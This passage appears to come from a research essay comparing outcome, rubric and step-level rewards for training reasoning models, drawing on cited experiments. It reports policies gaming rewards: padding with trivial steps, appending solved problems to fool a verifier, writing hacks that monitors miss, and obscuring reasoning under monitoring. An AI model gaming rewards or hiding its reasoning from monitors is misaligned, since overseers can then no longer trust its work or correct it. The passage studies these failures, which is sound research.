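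Partial credit of this kind still gives every token in an output the same weight. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a reward that weights parts of a solution differently but is computed only from final answers. Each maths solution was cut at five points, the chance of a correct final answer at each cut was estimated from four continuations, and each segment was rewarded for the change in that chance. In the four-step counting problem, a reward like this gave the invented count more credit than the honest one, so there is little reason to expect such a reward to discourage shortcuts.

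The experiment by Singh and colleagues is still a good test of the claim about variance. They measured the efficiency of an update, meaning the size of the part that points towards higher accuracy relative to the size of the whole update, including noise. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the segment reward made each update 1.56 times as efficient as in ordinary GRPO. After the same number of updates, the model was 1.5 percentage points more accurate than with ordinary GRPO. However, the extra continuations took up 91% of all generated tokens. For the same number of tokens, ordinary GRPO made 584 updates, compared with 50 for the segment reward, and finished 14.3 points ahead. At equal training time, its lead was 7.8 points.

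Versions that used less compute came closer to ordinary GRPO. With one continuation per cut, the deficit at equal tokens was 6.8 points. Replacing the continuations with a small learned predictor did about as well as GRPO at equal tokens and slightly worse at equal training time. In a separate set of runs, giving the segment reward a high weight lowered accuracy by 12.4 points, even though the measured direction of its update still agreed almost perfectly with the direction of higher accuracy. Singh and colleagues compared only accuracy, so these results show how cleaner updates affect learning in general, but not whether they change the mix of shortcuts and valid solutions.

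### One grade for the whole solution

Mang and colleagues added information about validity to the reward without scoring each step. For each maths problem, the language model Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote a rubric, a list of what a sound solution has to establish. A smaller model learned to grade whole solutions against the rubric from 0 to 10. The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO on about 9,000 problems in two runs that differed only in the reward. One run used this grade, and the other gave a reward of 1 for the right final answer.

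They also counted the flaws in solutions that reached the right answer:

| Flaw | Trained on final answers | Trained on rubric grades |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Operations with unchecked conditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Errors that didn't affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

Miracle steps, the flaw most closely tied to recalled answers, fell by 71%. Harmless errors became more common, probably because the model wrote longer derivations. On the 2024 AIME, the share of problems with at least one correct, soundly argued solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. The share with at least one correct answer, whether or not the argument was sound, rose less, from 57.9% to 83.9%.

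Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the grades for training the grader and judged the final solutions, so its judgements might have favoured the model trained on rubrics. A comparison with human judgements showed no such preference. Mang and colleagues concede that they can't separate the effect of the rubrics from the effect of a strong teacher. This hardly matters for the gradient-signal argument, because the policy learned from better judgements about validity either way.

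Lower noise is an unlikely explanation for the improvement. The grader is a language model that can give the same solution different grades on different readings, whereas a check of the final answer gives the same result every time. Density is harder to rule out, since the grade has eleven levels and the outcome reward only two. But scoring more steps evidently didn't guarantee better information about them. When Mang and colleagues tested how well different scorers recognise right answers with flawed reasoning, an existing step-level reward model had an F1 score of only 0.38, compared with 0.69 for the rubric grader.

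The coding environment of Wong and colleagues partly shows how noisy information about validity can be before it stops helping. They subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever a monitor flagged a program as a hack. The real monitors were a language model and a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations. They also simulated monitors by randomly flipping the true label, so that these monitors were right 90% or 70% of the time.

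With the real monitors, most runs still ended in hacking. The policy learned to write hacks that the monitors missed, such as by surrounding the code with innocent-looking explanations. The simulated monitors suppressed hacking at least as well, even when they were less accurate before training. A simulated monitor adds a lot of reward noise, more than a real one, because the same program may or may not incur the penalty. But at 90% accuracy it lowers the average reward for a hack to 0.8, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt. Its errors follow no pattern that the policy could exploit, so those averages hold throughout training and the penalty keeps discouraging hacks despite the noise.

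A step-level reward may also contain less information about validity than its name suggests. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. Their process reward was still one number per output, the fraction of the model's intermediate calculations that matched a reference solution, minus a penalty for excessive length. The table compares accuracy on the full test set with the share of logically well-formed solutions in a sample of 45 questions.

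| Reward | Accuracy | Well-formed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 33.13% | 56% |
| Outcome only | 53.75% | 40% |
| Process only | 63.73% | 22% |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.10% | 60% |

The process reward produced the highest accuracy, 10 points above the outcome reward. Palandye and colleagues write in their summary that it also made the steps more valid, but their figures for the pure process reward show the reverse. The solutions it produced were much longer and often contradicted themselves. One likely reason is that the reward depends only on whether the numbers match, not on the logic that connects them. However, each result comes from a single training run, and in the sample of 45 the gap between 22% and 40% is eight solutions. The researchers also didn't count how many right answers rested on bad reasoning, which would have measured shortcuts more directly.

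### Verdicts on separate steps

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared outcome feedback, which judges the final answer, with process feedback, which judges each step, on maths word problems. According to Palandye and colleagues' summary, outcome feedback needed fewer labels but often left the reasoning unreliable, while process feedback greatly reduced errors in the steps. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues collected 800,000 human judgements of individual steps. Researchers have mainly used verifiers trained on such data to choose the best of several finished solutions, which doesn't show what a policy would learn from the scores.

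An outcome reward can give individual steps the wrong feedback, which step-level rewards could correct. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined 1,000 solutions from a model with 8 billion parameters. In solutions with the right final answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, and an outcome reward would reinforce them. In solutions with a wrong final answer, 49.9% of the steps were correct, and an outcome reward would discourage them. The paper's method splits a rubric into separate rewards for each step. It improved accuracy on six tests and raised the share of faithful reasoning.

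Measuring the effect of reward density requires giving the policy the same information at different levels of detail. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *ScalePRM*. They trained a verifier to write a short explanation and a verdict for each step, then a verdict on the whole solution. They used its judgements in four ways to train a maths model with 7 billion parameters, and measured accuracy as an average over MATH-500 and the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025.

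| How training used the verifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the verdict on the whole solution | 41.13% |
| Overall verdict plus credit from each step onwards | 41.19% |
| Overall verdict, applied only to steps whose own verdict agrees with it | 44.0% |
| Overall verdict mixed with the share of correct steps | Lowest of the four |

Step-level credit helped in one version, made no difference in another and hurt in the third. The best version's lead of about 3 points is small for these tests, because each AIME has only 30 problems and solving one more moves the average by 1.1 points. The quality of the judgements made a bigger difference. When the verifier judged the steps without writing explanations, and training again used only the overall verdict, accuracy was 34.0%. A verifier that skipped the steps did about as well, at 33.53%. Rahman and colleagues didn't measure whether right answers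 came from sound reasoning.

Rahman and colleagues' work on the verifier's training data is more directly relevant to shortcuts. They had a language model check each solution 16 times without seeing the right answer, then labeled each step by majority vote. When the checker could see the right answer, the resulting verifier was slightly worse at finding errors. They explain that knowing the answer led the checker to approve flawed steps in solutions that ended correctly. A verifier trained on such labels would approve the solutions that step-level feedback is supposed to catch.

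*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses step scores only when the outcome reward provides no signal. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, training proceeds as in ordinary GRPO. If all the answers are wrong, a separate reward model scores the steps, and each token's weight depends on the scores from its own step onwards. The paper reports relative gains averaging about 20% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 12% for one with 7 billion. Average accuracy over six tests rose from 24.8% to 27.8% for the smaller model and from 42.0% to 43.6% for the larger one. Part of the smaller model's gain may be achievable without step scores, since Dr.GRPO, which uses only outcome rewards, averaged 26.6%.

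VeriGate can't help with a shortcut that earns the outcome reward. It uses step scores only when every response in a group fails, and a group containing such a shortcut has at least one response with a reward of 1. Agrawal and colleagues measure reward hacking, but they use the term for wrong answers with high step scores.

### How policies exploit the step scores

This second kind of hacking is common, and its form depends on how the trainer combines the scores. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, added them up. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems, giving it a reward of 5 for a right answer and up to 1 for each step. Six extra steps scored at 0.9 each therefore added more reward than a right answer. The model learned to write long series of trivial steps, some of them just a single word or an emoji.

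Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies. *Clip* subtracts a threshold from each step's score and caps the result at zero, so only steps that score below the threshold affect the reward, and they lower it. *Delta* subtracts the next step's score from each step's score. Adding up these differences from a given step onwards cancels the later scores, so the weight on that step's tokens depends on its own score and the final result, and extra steps bring no extra reward.

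| Reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.90% |
| Right answer only | 30.58% |
| Right answer plus summed step scores | 11.16% |
| With Clip | 30.30% |
| With Delta | 30.68% |
| With both | 31.44% |

The remedies prevented the collapse, but even the best combination raised accuracy by less than a point over rewarding only the right answer. The gains were somewhat larger when the model sampled its answers instead of always choosing the most likely token. Gao and colleagues, too, measured only accuracy.

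Averaging the scores doesn't stop padding either. A solution with one false step out of four is 75% correct, but if the model splits the three true steps into nineteen, the solution becomes 95% correct. Rahman and colleagues saw this behaviour when they mixed the share of correct steps into the reward. Dividing each step's reward by the number of steps instead led the policy to put the whole solution into a single step, because one correct step earned 1 while each of four correct steps earned only 0.25. Rahman and colleagues used penalties to counter both behaviours. They also needed strict format rules, because without them the policy learned to append an unrelated problem that it had already solved. The verifier judged the appended problem and gave full marks, while accuracy on the real problem fell to almost zero.

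Multiplying the step scores removes the incentive for padding, since an extra step's score is at most 1 and can't raise the product, but the policy can still exploit the scorer's errors. When Agrawal and colleagues replaced the outcome reward with this product, the smaller model's accuracy on MATH-500 was 14.2%, compared with 39.8% for ordinary GRPO. On a set of hard problems, the smaller model's solutions averaged 0.51 under the reward model used in training but only 0.03 under an independent one. With VeriGate, the two averages were 0.20 and 0.14. The larger model was much less affected, and its accuracy on MATH-500 fell by less than a point.

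Rubrics can have the same weakness. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), the judge sometimes gave high scores to responses that merely claimed to be correct or to satisfy the rubric. The paper's stricter scoring requires the judge to quote supporting text and then checks the quoted lines.

Penalising a shortcut that appears in the written steps can also hide it without removing it. According to Baker and colleagues (2025), cited by Wong and colleagues, a model penalised when a monitor finds reward hacking in its written reasoning can learn to obscure its reasoning and keep hacking.

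### Changing one thing at a time

Chauhan's comparison of outcome and step-level rewards can't separate the effects of density, validity information and noise, because switching rewards may change all three. None of the later experiments varies each factor separately while counting shortcuts. A clean test would need a task with a known loophole, a verifier that judges each step, and a separate check for shortcuts that isn't used in training. It would also need a fixed number of steps, so that the policy couldn't gain reward by splitting or merging them.

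The trainer could vary the density of the reward by giving each step its own score in some runs and giving the whole output the average of its step scores in others. The outcome reward and its weight would stay the same.

Removing the information about validity without changing anything else is harder. Singh and colleagues shuffled their segment rewards within each solution as a control for one of their gradient measurements, and the shuffled version no longer pointed towards higher accuracy. In a training run, however, random shuffling would add noise by giving the same output a different score each time. A better substitute would be a hash, a fixed rule that turns a text into an arbitrary number. The trainer could convert these numbers into scores with the same distribution as the real verdicts. The same text would then always get the same score, but the score would be unrelated to whether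 the reasoning was sound.

The trainer could vary noise by adding zero-mean random numbers to both the real verdicts and the substitutes, again without GRPO's division. If low noise protects against shortcuts, the shortcuts should return when the real verdicts become noisy. If the information in the real verdicts protects against them instead, the substitutes should fail even without noise, and the real verdicts should still work with it, though perhaps more slowly.

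Two settings for each of the three factors make eight conditions, and ten seeds per condition make 80 runs. That is feasible, since Wong and colleagues did 670 training runs for their paper.
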